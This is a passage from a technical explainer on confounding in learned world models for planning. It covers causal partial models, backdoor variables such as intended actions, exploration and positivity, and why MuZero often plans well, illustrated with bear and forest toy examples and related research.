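Without z, this exchange fails. A model with overshoot learns p(y₃ | s₀, a₀, a₁, a₂), which equals the interventional conditional only if a₁ carries no information about the environment beyond s₀ and a₀. But the agent chose a₁ after seeing y₁, which the model does not condition on. In the bear example, the exchange replaces the true 50% chance of a teddy with 86%, the share of teddies among the recorded hugs.

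The published proof covers fixed sequences of actions, while a planner also needs to evaluate policies that react to new information. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the effect of such a policy is a weighted sum of the effects of fixed action sequences, with weights given by the probability that the policy would choose each action in the circumstances. The proof above gives the correct joint probability of z₁, z₂ and y₃ for every fixed sequence. Multiplying by ψ(a₁ | h₁, z₁) and ψ(a₂ | h₂, z₂) and summing over the actions extends it to ψ. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (2010) gave a similar result earlier for medical treatment, showing that applying the backdoor criterion one step at a time is enough to work out the effects of strategies that respond to new information.

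In medicine, however, the assumptions behind such results are hard to check. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) points out that when hidden variables influence the treatments, the usual formula works only if it includes those variables, and their probabilities can't be estimated from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues add that hidden confounders are difficult to rule out unless a known randomisation procedure or other causal assumptions guarantee their absence. An agent with a split policy has such a procedure built in. According to Yu, a model of observed outcomes can be treated as a model of interventions only if the actions vary enough and there is a valid argument for reading its predictions causally. The agent meets the first condition by exploring and the second by recording z.

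### Why setting single actions is not enough

A planner that compares only fixed actions can choose badly even if it predicts the effect of each one correctly, as in Murphy's example of the two moves. In the forest, the best fixed action is do(hug), which gives an expected reward of 0.25. If staying at home gave 0.3, this planner would keep the agent there, even though reacting to the bear can give 0.5. A planner that could replace the policy π(a | z) with ψ(a | z) would compute an expected reward of at least 0.425 for the forest.

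The results differ because a planner with fixed actions averages over the possible intentions before picking the best action, while a planner with a policy picks the best action for each intention and then averages.

Medical statisticians faced the same limitation when they studied treatments given over time. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the "g" in Robins's "g-formula" refers to generalised treatment regimes, which include regimes that adapt to the patient. In one example, all patients start antiretroviral treatment, and only those whose CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) is still low continue it. The best regime for a drug almost always adapts, because doctors have to stop the treatment if it becomes toxic.

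Newer medical research uses something very close to the intended action. In *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values*, Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2026) study rules based on the treatment a patient would have received at that point if nobody had intervened. Under one such rule, the first time doctors would put a patient on invasive ventilation, the patient gets non-invasive support instead. After that, the patient gets whatever treatment the doctors choose.

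To apply this rule on the third day, one has to know whether the doctors would have started invasive ventilation on the second day. One can't tell this from the treatments actually given, because they include only non-invasive support. For the same reason, the causal partial model has to keep both zₜ and aₜ in its internal state.

Díaz and colleagues have data on only one treatment per step, the one the patient received, so they have to assume that, given the recorded history, the unrecorded influences on treatment are unrelated to the unrecorded influences on what happens later. An exploring agent, by contrast, sometimes intends one action and takes another purely by chance, and its records include both.

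Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which fixed actions reveal nothing useful. A casino sets up its slot machines in pairs, one blinking and one not. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk. The machine a gambler is drawn to depends on drunkenness and on which machine is blinking, and the casino makes that machine pay out less. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time.

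When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, both machines in a pair pay out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Always playing one machine is therefore no better than always playing the other. But a gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and plays the other instead, wins 45% of the time.

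## Which variable should the model carry, and which policies can it then judge?

The intended action is the simplest useful backdoor variable, but not the only one. The choice of z determines how much the model has to predict and which plans the planner can compare.

Rezende and colleagues discuss seven choices for z. In the table, n is the number of available actions, and the third column gives the number of branches that z adds after each action in a search.

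| Choice of z | What the model must predict | Branches | What z reveals about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing extra | None | Nothing |
| Intended action | One of n actions | n | Only differences that changed the intention |
| Intended action plus k bits of the observation | The action and the bits | Up to n × 2ᵏ | The same, plus whatever the bits record |
| Action probabilities | A vector of n numbers | Too many to list | How strongly the agent favoured each action |
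| Intermediate network layer | Every number in the layer | Depends on the layer's size and precision | Whatever the layer retains |
| Cluster index | One of K clusters | K | Whatever separates the clusters |
| Full agent state | Everything the agent remembers | Too many to list | Everything the agent knows about it |

The intended action suits a tree search because it has few possible values, and their number doesn't grow with the complexity of the scene. The five-step search with 4 actions and 10 possible next states had about 100 million branches. Replacing the 10 states with 4 possible intentions reduces that to 16⁵, or about 1 million. This is still about 1,000 times as many as the 1,024 branches that the model with overshoot needs.

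Predicting the intention may not require a new network, because MuZero-style agents already have one that predicts which action they will choose. Rezende and colleagues reused that network. They also saved the probabilities m(z | s) instead of a single intention. Each time the training program replayed a trajectory, they drew a new z consistent with the executed action.

The full agent state always works as a backdoor variable, but it is hard to predict. In Rezende and colleagues' 3D maze, the recurrent network had 512 units, so a model of its state would have to predict hundreds of numbers at every step. Many of them may be irrelevant to the reward, and sampling them makes simulations vary more from run to run.

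Action probabilities contain more information than the intention. For example, an agent might run from one animal with probability 99% and from another with probability 70%, even though it would usually intend to run from both. A model that carries these probabilities has to predict continuous numbers, for which Rezende and colleagues used a mixture of ten Dirichlet distributions (a standard family of distributions over probability vectors). If the model carries an intermediate layer instead, designers also have to decide how precisely it should predict each number. Rounding the layer's values makes them easier to model, but the rest of the policy must then use the rounded values too.

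The correction still works if z includes parts of the observation as well as the intended action, because once the intended action is known, only chance affects the action taken.

This extra information is useful only if a hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues show that without such a variable, the best policy that uses intentions does no better than the best policy that ignores them.

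### Why a cluster index may fail

A training program can get a small z from a rich variable, such as the observation, by sorting the variable's values into K groups and using the group number as z. Designers control the branching by choosing K. But the agent still bases its action on the whole observation, so the action can carry information that the group number lacks.

Suppose the program sorts images of the forest into two groups. Lighting affects more pixels than the bear, so one group contains the bright images and the other the dark ones. Teddies and grizzlies are equally common in both. If the old agent responded correctly to 90% of bears, 90% of the hugs in each group went to teddies. The model therefore predicts 0.85 for hugging in either group, and averaging over the groups still gives 0.85 instead of the correct 0.25. The grouping doubles the number of branches in the search at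 that step without reducing the error.

According to Rezende and colleagues, a cluster index is guaranteed to work only if the model can reconstruct the original variable from it without error. That could take an unrealistic number of clusters when observations are full of irrelevant detail, such as lighting. Clustering the action probabilities should be safer, because lighting changes them only if it changes the agent's behaviour. An index would also work if the agent chose its action from the index alone, but the agent could then respond only to differences between clusters. The same issue arises for the codes that some later planners learn to represent chance events.

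### Which policies the model can evaluate

The causal partial model can evaluate any policy of the form

ψ(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z₁, …, zₜ)

Each action may depend on the starting state, the earlier actions and the variables z recorded so far. Anything else the agent observes can affect the plan only through z. The reading notes *Causally Correct Partial Models* describe this as second-hand information about past observations.

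The model's predictions also hold only while the first half of the policy, m, stays fixed. Suppose further training raises the accuracy of the agent's intentions from 90% to 100%. Every bear the agent intends to hug is now a teddy, so hugging after that intention is worth 1, but the old model still predicts 0.85. Designers therefore have to keep retraining the model as the agent learns.

To evaluate a policy that reacts to another feature, such as the bear's size, designers can collect new data by running that policy and then retrain the model. If the old records include the images, designers can instead add the feature to z and retrain on those records.

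A model of all observations has no such restriction. It generates whatever a new policy might react to, so in principle one trained model can evaluate any policy, provided the records contain everything that influenced the old actions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that, in driving data, conditioning on a recorded action is the same as setting it only if the action carries no information beyond the recorded history. This condition can fail because a human driver may have reacted to something that no camera captured.

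The model also has to learn what each action does, which is difficult when the data contain little variety. Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed and changed the action they gave to models of all observations. The predictions changed less in situations where the expert's goal had strongly constrained its choices. In pushing or grasping tasks, a new goal often increased prediction errors by a factor of ten to a thousand.

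### When two animals prompt the same intention

A planner using a causal partial model can miss the best policy even when the model's predictions are correct. Suppose half the animals in the forest are teddies, a quarter are grizzlies and a quarter are pandas. Hugging a panda gives a reward of 0.4, and staying at home gives 0.55. The agent always intends to hug teddies and run from the other two, and it explores often enough for the model to learn the effects of both actions.

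After an intention to run, the animal is equally likely to be a grizzly or a panda. The model predicts 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05 for a hug, which is the average reward an agent would get if it hugged every animal it intended to run from. The planner's best policy in the forest is therefore to follow every intention. This policy is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the planner stays at home.

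An agent that hugged teddies and pandas and ran only from grizzlies would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6. A planner with a model of all observations could find this policy and would go to the forest. The causal partial model can't evaluate this policy, because a panda and a grizzly produce the same z. Adding one bit to z to record whether the animal is black and white would let the model evaluate it.

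Planning again inside the forest also helps. Once the agent sees a panda, the model receives the panda as part of the current state. It then predicts 0.4 for a hug and 0 for running away, so the planner chooses the hug. Rezende and colleagues recommend searching for better actions in these later states too, and retraining the model on data from the improved policy. If hugging pandas became the agent's new intention, the retrained model would value the forest at 0.6. But while the planner prefers to stay at home, the agent will reach the forest only by exploring.

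### Why some actions have to be random

With ε-exploration, the second half of the policy is

π(a | z) = (1 − ε) 1[a = z] + ε/n

where 1[a = z] equals 1 if a is the intended action and 0 otherwise. Every action has a probability of at least ε/n after every intention, so positivity holds whenever ε is above zero.

If ε is zero, the agent never hugs a bear it intended to run from, so its records would be the same whether that hug earned −0.5 or 10. This is the untried-action case in Yu's theorem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a similar concern about agents that reason about actions they have not tried.

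A perfectly trained causal partial model's predictions don't depend on the value of ε as long as it is above zero, as the backdoor formula implies. The table compares predictions for the plan of hugging every bear in the earlier forest example, with equal numbers of teddies and grizzlies and assuming that the agent's intentions always match the bear. The plan's true value is 0.25.

| ε | Non-causal model | Causal partial model | Hugs after an intention to run, per 1,000 visits |
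|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Undetermined | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 250 |

In the data, a hug goes to a teddy with probability 1 − ε/2, so the non-causal model predicts a reward of 1 − 0.75ε. The causal partial model's prediction stays at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, because exploration doesn't change which bears the agent intends to hug. Rezende and colleagues calculate the value of the best policy in each model and find that, as ε rises, this value stays constant in the causal model but falls from 1 to 0.25 in the non-causal model.

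In the bottom row of the table, ε is 1, so the agent records its intentions but acts entirely at random. Bareinboim and colleagues propose a trial that begins this way. For a set number of rounds, the experimenter interrupts the agent just before it acts, records its intention and picks the action at random. After that, the agent takes the action that had the highest average reward for its current intention.

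A larger ε produces more examples of unintended actions but lowers the agent's average reward. At ε = 0.1, an agent with perfect intentions averages about 0.46 in the forest instead of 0.5. At ε = 0.01, the value Rezende and colleagues used in their tree-search experiments, the agent in the table hugs a grizzly only two or three times in 1,000 visits. Long plans need even more data. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each particular unintended action has a probability of 1 in 40, so three particular ones in a row occur about once in 64,000 attempts.

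Acting entirely at random has a different drawback, which is that the agent may rarely reach the situations that matter. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and tested planning on ten new ones. Without new data, the average score was 0.28 out of 1. Further training that included 50 expert trajectories per task raised it to 0.36, while the same number of random trajectories lowered it to 0.23.

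How an agent explores can also make the correction fail, as the safety override did. If the agent explores more when it is unsure which bear it sees, an unintended action is evidence that the bear was hard to identify. Designers would then have to include the exploration rate in z.

When z is the vector of action probabilities, the agent can explore just by sampling its action from them. But as the agent becomes more certain, some probabilities approach zero and positivity weakens. Rezende and colleagues give this as the reason for a failure late in their maze training.

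### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof of causal correctness covers changes to the policy, but not to the environment. Suppose the agent's intentions are right 90% of the time and the share of teddies falls from a half to a fifth. Only 69% of the bears it intends to hug are now teddies, so hugging one of these bears is worth 0.54 on average, but a model learned before the change still predicts 0.85. A model of all observations would also overestimate how often the agent meets a teddy, but it would still correctly predict the reward for hugging a visible teddy or grizzly.

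The proof also assumes perfect training, which no finite dataset can ensure. When exploration is low, a network could ignore the intention almost entirely, and training would do little to correct this because the average error would be small. For example, if ε is 0.01 and there are two actions, the intended and executed actions agree 99.5% of the time. If the intentions always match the bear, predicting 0.99 for every hug gives an average squared error of only about 0.006 over all forest visits. But that network would assign a value of 0.99 to hugging any bear, just as the non-causal model does.

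Hansen and Wang use a test that could reveal this kind of mistake. They shuffle the actions among examples and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they conclude that the model does not use the actions. On the ten new tasks, shuffling raised their original model's error by only 12%. After further training that included the 50 expert trajectories per task, shuffling roughly doubled the error. Shuffling z while keeping the actions in place would show whether a causal partial model uses its backdoor variable.

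## What did the experiments find?

Rezende and colleagues tested the correction in six ways. In the first two tests, they calculated what perfectly trained models would predict about the bears. In the other four, they trained neural networks, first on the bears and then on a simple video game and a 3D maze.

| Test | Environment | Model | Backdoor variable | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policies | FuzzyBear and AvoidFuzzyBear | Calculated | Intended action | 500 policies |
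| Exploration sweep | FuzzyBear and AvoidFuzzyBear | Calculated | Intended action | None needed |
| Planning by search | AvoidFuzzyBear | Trained | Intended action | At least 8 runs |
| Learning inside the model | AvoidFuzzyBear | Trained | Intended action | 50 runs |
| Planning by search | MiniPacman | Trained | Intended action | At least 8 runs |
| Simulated food | 3D T-maze | Trained | Action probabilities | At least 5 runs |

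### Exact calculations with 500 policies

In the first test, Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random behaviour policies and worked out what each kind of model would learn from each policy's data. They then calculated the value of the best plan in each model and plotted it against the behaviour policy's actual reward. They trained no neural network, so training errors could not affect the comparison.

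The value of the best plan in the causal model is

max over a₀ of Σ p(z₁ | s₀, a₀) × (max over a₁ of the expected reward given s₀, a₀, z₁ and a₁)

where the sum runs over z₁, and longer plans repeat the pattern. The causal calculation revises the probability of each bear using m(z | s), the agent's chance of forming the intention, where the non-causal one uses π(a | s).

In FuzzyBear, the causal model's value was never lower than what the behaviour policy earned, and an agent could always achieve that value in the real environment. As expected, the non-causal model was too optimistic when the behaviour policy was good and too pessimistic when it was bad.

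FuzzyBear is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a policy hugs teddies with probability p and grizzlies with probability g, and that exploration is negligible. It earns V = 0.5p − 0.25g per visit. The best plans in the two models are then worth

non-causal: max(0, (p − 0.5g) / (p + g))

causal: max(0, V) + max(0, 0.25 − V)

| Behaviour policy | Earned per visit | Non-causal value | Causal value |
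|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs every teddy and no grizzlies | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hugs half the teddies and no grizzlies | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Hugs every bear | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hugs 1% of teddies and no grizzlies | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Hugs every grizzly and no teddies | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The second and third policies earn the same amount, but the non-causal model makes wrong predictions only for the second. Its error depends on how selectively the agent hugs, and an agent that hugs one teddy in a hundred can be very selective while earning almost nothing. Good policies tend to be selective, so optimism generally rises with policy quality in the plot.

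In AvoidFuzzyBear, the causal planner stayed at home for all 500 policies and correctly estimated a value of 0.6. Rezende and colleagues describe the non-causal planner's values as varied and overly optimistic, and say that it wrongly chose the forest. By the formula above, it makes this mistake only when g is less than 4/11 of p. If p and g were each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it would do so for about 18% of policies and correctly stay at home for the rest.

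The second test varied the exploration rate ε for an agent whose intentions were always right. Only the non-causal model's value changed with ε. In FuzzyBear, that value started at 1.0 and stayed above 0.5, the most any policy can earn, until two thirds of the agent's actions were random. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the causal model's value was 0.6 for every ε above zero.

These two tests confirm the algebra in an environment with a single decision after the forest. They can't show whether a network trained on a limited number of visits will learn the right averages.

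### Searching with trained models

The third test used networks trained on AvoidFuzzyBear. The planner was expectimax, a search that takes the best option wherever the agent chooses and the average wherever chance decides. Its three levels were the choice between home and forest, then the intention, then the choice between hugging and running. The agent carried out the chosen actions in the real environment.

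The search consistently preferred the forest when it used the non-causal model. All the other models solved the task, including two that used a cluster index as z. This is only weak evidence for clustering, because the bears in this task have no irrelevant details, such as lighting, that could make a cluster index fail.

The non-causal model misled the agent only when the search went at least three levels deep. A shallower search stops before the hug and relies on the learned value of visiting the forest, and that value is not confounded.

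This experiment isolates the prediction error well, because the non-causal planner's inability to react to the bear can't explain its choice. A planner restricted to fixed actions would still have stayed at home if its model had given the correct value of 0.25 for hugging every bear.

Rezende and colleagues also tried 50 simulations per decision of a tree search like MuZero's, which mostly explores promising branches. They raised the share of teddies from 50% to 55% for this test. Hugging every bear then gives an expected reward of 0.325, and the best forest policy gives 0.55, so staying at home for 0.6 is still the best choice.

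The change made the failure easier to provoke. Rezende and colleagues note that MuZero has less trouble when teddies are in the minority. They also note that it did surprisingly well in random environments even with a non-causal model, partly because its search also uses the unconfounded value of the first action. They present the tree-search results as learning curves, so the size of the remaining loss is hard to state precisely.

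### Learning a policy inside the model

A world model can also generate practice data. In the fourth test, an agent learned its policy entirely from simulated experience, an approach known as Dyna. The model was trained on records in which the old agent visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. Such records might come from an agent still learning, or from one exploring for reasons other than reward.

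The simulated state contains less than the agent's real state, so the method needs two versions of the policy. One acts on the real state, and the other acts on the model's state and the simulated intention. Training penalises differences between the values the two versions assign to corresponding states. Without this penalty, the value estimate at the end of each simulation would not be tied to the values of real states.

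Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the non-causal model earned a reward of less than 0.6, although the model predicted more than 0.6. The policy trained in the causal model earned the optimal reward of 0.6, as that model predicted. Rezende and colleagues call this a proof of principle.

The design makes a borderline result unlikely, because the agent that produced the records was 90% accurate, well above the roughly 73% at which the non-causal planner starts to prefer the forest. With records from an agent below that threshold, the non-causal planner would probably have stayed at home too.

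### MiniPacman

Rezende and colleagues also used MiniPacman, a small 2D version of the arcade game. Unlike the bear experiment, it was not designed to expose the problem, but they made it harder for this test. Each game began with two ghosts, and another was added after every two levels. Each ghost moved with probability 0.5 at each step, so the planner could not know exactly where it would be.

All the models learned from the same data, which came from a single policy trained beforehand with a one-step search, so no model could do better just because its planner had explored more usefully. Sharing the data also meant that no planner could test its chosen actions in the real game and learn from the results. Expectimax did worse under this restriction than when it trained on data from its own play.

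Planning with the non-causal model yielded visibly lower rewards than planning with the causal model, using either expectimax or tree search. With the causal model, tree search found a much better policy than the one that had produced the data. The paper shows these results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and does not tabulate the final scores.

The cause of the difference is less clear here than in AvoidFuzzyBear. The causal planner can make a later move depend on an intention, which carries some information about where the ghosts have gone. The non-causal planner can only compare fixed sequences of moves, so it would be at a disadvantage in a game with random ghosts even if its predictions for those sequences were correct.

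A third planner could separate the two effects. It would use the causal model to predict the results of fixed sequences, averaging over the intentions without reacting to them. Its lead over the non-causal planner would measure the harm from confounding, and the remaining gap to the full causal planner would measure the benefit of reacting. Rezende and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

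### Food in the 3D maze

The last experiment tested a model's simulations in a visually rich environment. An agent starts in a closed corridor and looks for food, which appears at random on the left or right. The wall colours change every episode. Rezende and colleagues trained the model alongside the agent and used the agent's action probabilities as z.

Each model received three frames that did not reveal where the food was. It then received the actions that the trained agent had gone on to take in the real maze, and generated the images that would follow. In the real maze, the agent could see the food and walk towards it. The model was not given the food's location, so if it treated the turn as an arbitrary choice, it should have generated food about half the time.

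For each of 30 episodes per run, a program checked the first 25 frames of five simulations for the colour of the food blocks. The causal model produced food in about half of its simulations, while the non-causal model produced it far more often, as if turning left made food appear on the left.

The researchers also gave the causal model the real agent's action probabilities, z, along with its actions. The model then consistently produced food. This is correct, because the probabilities show which side the agent had seen the food on. The model had learned to take that information from z rather than from the turn itself.

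This is the paper's most demanding test of prediction, but no agent used the simulations to plan a route. The result therefore does not show whether the correction would help an agent collect more food.

### The failure late in training

Rezende and colleagues generated the good maze results after 15 to 20 million frames of training, shortly after the agent had reached its best performance and while its choices still varied. As the policy became more deterministic, the causal model predicted food more and more often, until it was over-optimistic in much the same way as the non-causal model.

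The cause is the weakening of positivity mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent that sees food on the right turns right 95% of the time. The records then include some left turns made when the probabilities favoured the right, and the model can learn that these lead to no food. If the agent turns right 99.99% of the time, the records contain almost no such left turns. A simulation can still draw probabilities that favour the right and combine them with a forced left turn, but the model has hardly any data on what happens next.

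Rezende and colleagues recommend keeping some random exploration while training the model. This follows from the theory, but they don't show a maze run that uses it. The exact calculations also don't show how much exploration is enough, because they assume the model has already learned the effect of every action, however rare.

An agent that doesn't explore deliberately could lose the correction just as it becomes skilled, when its actions reveal the most about what it has seen.

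### Replications and later evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Two surveys, one by Kaddour and colleagues and the other titled *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result but do not test it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* summarises the error as overestimating the rewards of suboptimal actions and omits the pessimism caused by bad behaviour policies.

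The support for the correction is uneven. The proof applies to environments of any size but assumes a perfectly trained model. Trained networks behave as predicted in the bear example, and MiniPacman is the only other environment in which Rezende and colleagues measured how much reward a planner earned. They did not test the causal partial model on the full set of Atari games, on board games or on a robot, and there seems to be no later test at that scale.

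A later paper, *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020), illustrates the underlying problem with the game of Simon Says. A skilled player wins by responding to each call, so a model that receives only the actions will predict a win for any sequence in that player's records, even if the player performs it without listening to the calls.

Their own agent, GLAMOR, learns to reach goals specified by an image. It scores a sequence of actions by the ratio

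p(actions | starting state, goal reached) / p(actions | starting state)

Dividing by the second probability stops the planner from favouring a sequence just because the old policy used it often. But by Bayes' rule, the ratio is still proportional to the observational probability of reaching the goal after those actions, so it would be misleading if the old policy's choices had depended on information that isn't in the model.

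Paster and colleagues avoided this by collecting data with fixed plans. The agent saw the starting state and a goal, planned a sequence of actions and followed it for the rest of the episode, apart from random exploration. Its later actions therefore could not reveal what it had seen along the way. Because the plans were aimed at goals, the agent did not have to rely on random wandering to reach interesting situations. This eases Rezende and colleagues' concern about policies that ignore their observations.

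GLAMOR matched or beat two other goal-reaching methods on 17 of 21 tasks, drawn from Atari games and simulated control problems. Paster and colleagues report that non-reactive exploration had "a negligible effect" in their setting, which suggests that collecting data with fixed plans did little to hurt performance there. The result may also mean that reactive data would have done little harm, since the control tasks are deterministic and the Atari games had only limited randomness added. Paster and colleagues did not test a backdoor variable.

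More recent theory confirms that the error can be severe outside world models. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) studies critics, networks that estimate the total future reward of an action or, in this case, a short sequence of actions. Such a critic receives the starting state and the whole sequence but none of the states in between. If the old policy reacted to those states, the critic has the same problem as a model with overshoot.

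Li and colleagues measure the problem by comparing the distribution of states that followed a sequence of actions in the data with the distribution that would follow if an agent carried out the same sequence blindly. They prove that if the two distributions are close for every recorded sequence, the learned policy is near-optimal among all policies, including those that react. In the 90% bear example, the distributions are far apart because 90% of recorded hugs went to teddies, but only 50% of blind hugs would.

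Li and colleagues construct cases where the average difference is arbitrarily small, but the learned policy loses almost half of the highest possible total reward. In these cases the best fixed action sequences do as well as the best reactive policy, so the whole loss comes from misjudging the sequences.

The agent that hugs 1% of teddies and no grizzlies shows how this can happen. On average, its records differ very little from those of an agent that hugs bears at the same low rate regardless of type, because both almost always run away. But all of the first agent's few hugs earned a reward of 1, so a planner that maximizes predicted reward will choose to hug.

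## Why does MuZero often plan well all the same?

MuZero uses a model with overshoot, so confounding can mislead its planner. It still plans well in many random environments, mostly because of how it searches.

### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three networks. A representation network turns the observations so far into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network computes a policy and a value from each hidden state.

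The search grows a tree from the current state, one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows the highest-scoring actions until it reaches one it hasn't tried. The dynamics network then adds a new state to the tree, and the search averages that state's value into its estimate for every action on the path. An action's score is

Q(s, a) + c P(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the action's average result so far, and P is the policy prior, the probability that the prediction network assigns to the action. N(s, a) counts the visits to this action, N(s) counts the visits to all actions from state s, and c is about 1.25. After 50 simulations in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, the agent picks an action, favouring those the search visited most.

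Schrittwieser and colleagues define the value as the expected future reward given the past observations and the actions taken since, which is an observational conditional. Rezende and colleagues point out that this value is correct after one action but can be wrong after two, because confounding enters at the second action.

In AvoidFuzzyBear, when trained on records from the agent that was right about 90% of the bears, MuZero's model correctly predicts an expected reward of 0.6 for staying at home and 0.425 for entering the forest. For entering and then hugging, it predicts 0.85 instead of 0.25.

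### What holds the error back

Rezende and colleagues examined MuZero's search trees in this environment and found four features that protect it.

One reason is that MuZero's value for the first action is correct. The first simulation to enter the forest returns 0.425, which is less than the 0.6 for staying at home. This counts against entering the forest before the search has evaluated a hug.

The policy prior can strengthen this effect. Suppose that 48 of the first 49 simulations chose home, and that the search has rescaled its estimates to 1 for home and 0 for the forest. If the prior gives the forest a probability of 10%, the forest's score is 1.25 × 0.1 × 7 / 2, or about 0.44, and the search chooses home again. With a prior of 50%, the score would be about 2.2, so the search would have tried the forest again much earlier.

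The prior also matters inside the forest. The model has no information about which bear is there, so its predicted policy averages over both. For an agent that responds correctly, that average favours hugging only if most of the bears are teddies. This probably explains why MuZero had less trouble when teddies were the minority.

Averaging delays the error further. Suppose the search keeps returning to the forest, runs on one of those visits and hugs on the rest. The forest's average, including the first visit's 0.425, is 0.595 after five visits and passes 0.6 only on the sixth. Expectimax has no such delay because it values the forest by the best available action, which gives 0.85 as soon as it considers the hug.

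The last feature appears only when the search includes chance nodes, which branch over possible events. The non-causal model ignores which event occurred, but the extra branches use up simulations and keep the search shallow, so the search relies more on the correct value of the first action. Rezende and colleagues found that this helped, though they don't recommend combining chance nodes with a non-causal model.

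None of these features corrects the model. The prior offers little protection once the wrong branch is favoured, and enough simulations can outweigh the correct first value.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero also performed well on Atari with a single search simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Increasing the number of simulations to about 100 improved its scores slightly. The policy network acts on the real current observation, so an agent that mostly follows it is less exposed to errors in imagined second steps.

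### Errors that are not confounding

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's model evaluates policies other than the one that produced its data. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout.

| Environment | Agents | Training steps | Length of action sequences tested | Search without the policy prior |
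|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | 8 | Partly worked |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | 4 | Failed |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | 4 | Failed |

Starting from states that each agent had reached, He and colleagues ran every action sequence of a given length in both the model and the real environment. The model's reward predictions were less accurate for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

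They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A planner using such a model may fail to identify a better policy even if it searches for one.

To measure the effect on planning, they replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions and evaluated new states with simulated play instead of the value network. The last column of the table shows the results. With the policy prior restored, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, planning didn't beat the policy network at all.

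Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the policy prior steers the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts accurately. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller when the search used the prior.

These errors should come entirely from too little data and imperfect learning. The model does worst on unfamiliar policies, which confounding could also cause, but all three environments are deterministic and fully observed, so confounding can't arise once the model has the starting state. He et al. do not discuss confounding, so this is an inference from their design.

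The policy prior thus protects MuZero from two different problems by keeping the search close to past behaviour. This restriction also makes the search less likely to find a policy much better than the old one.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards broadly followed the real games even over long simulations. In three Atari games, the decoded images drifted from the real games after about five steps, the length of the simulations used in training. The researchers found that planning could compensate for these inaccuracies, but that very large search trees could weaken play. The games they tested have little or no randomness, so a decline in play with more search doesn't by itself show that a model is confounded.

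### Chess without the opponent's moves

In chess, MuZero's model normally receives both players' moves, so it has all the information needed to determine the next position. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) removed the opponent's moves from the model's inputs, so the opponent became an unpredictable part of the environment, much like the bears.

The models learned from about 3.5 million recorded games, mostly or entirely between people, and each agent then played 200 test games against the chess program Stockfish. MuZero played far worse without the opponent's moves, and more simulations made it play even worse.

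Confounding is a likely cause. Suppose that in the recorded games White makes a quiet move and then captures Black's queen, which is possible only because Black left it exposed. A model that receives White's two moves without Black's reply can learn that the capture leads to a win, so a planner may choose the quiet move to set up a capture that depends on Black blundering.

As in MiniPacman, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because a planner that can't represent the opponent's replies also can't plan responses to them. Ozair and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's failure to account for the unseen moves, but don't separate the two causes.

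Their own planner represents each reply by a pair of learned codes. An encoder reads the position after the reply and picks one code from each of two sets of 128, which allows 16,384 combinations. A decoder has to reconstruct the new position from the earlier positions, the player's moves and the pair of codes. A second network learns to predict the codes, and the search alternates between the player's moves and these codes.

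With codes, the planner played about as well as the version of MuZero that received both players' moves, but only when the search assumed that the opponent would choose the replies worst for the player. When the search treated the opponent as neutral, the planner played less well, and more simulations didn't seem to help. Ozair and colleagues explain that the model had learned to predict the replies of players of widely varying strength, which could differ greatly from Stockfish's. A correction for changes of policy would not fix this, because the change is in the environment.

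### Stochastic MuZero

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) added learned codes to MuZero itself. Its planner, Stochastic MuZero, splits each step in two. The action first leads to an "afterstate", the situation before the chance event, and a code for that event then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after a player's move but before the next roll of the dice.

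Backgammon shows why the codes matter. A player can move four checkers six points each only after rolling a double six. A model with overshoot, trained on records of such games, would therefore infer a double six from that move. Its planner could then in effect choose the roll by including the move in a plan. In Stochastic MuZero, the search draws the code for the roll before it chooses the move, so the plan can't influence the roll.

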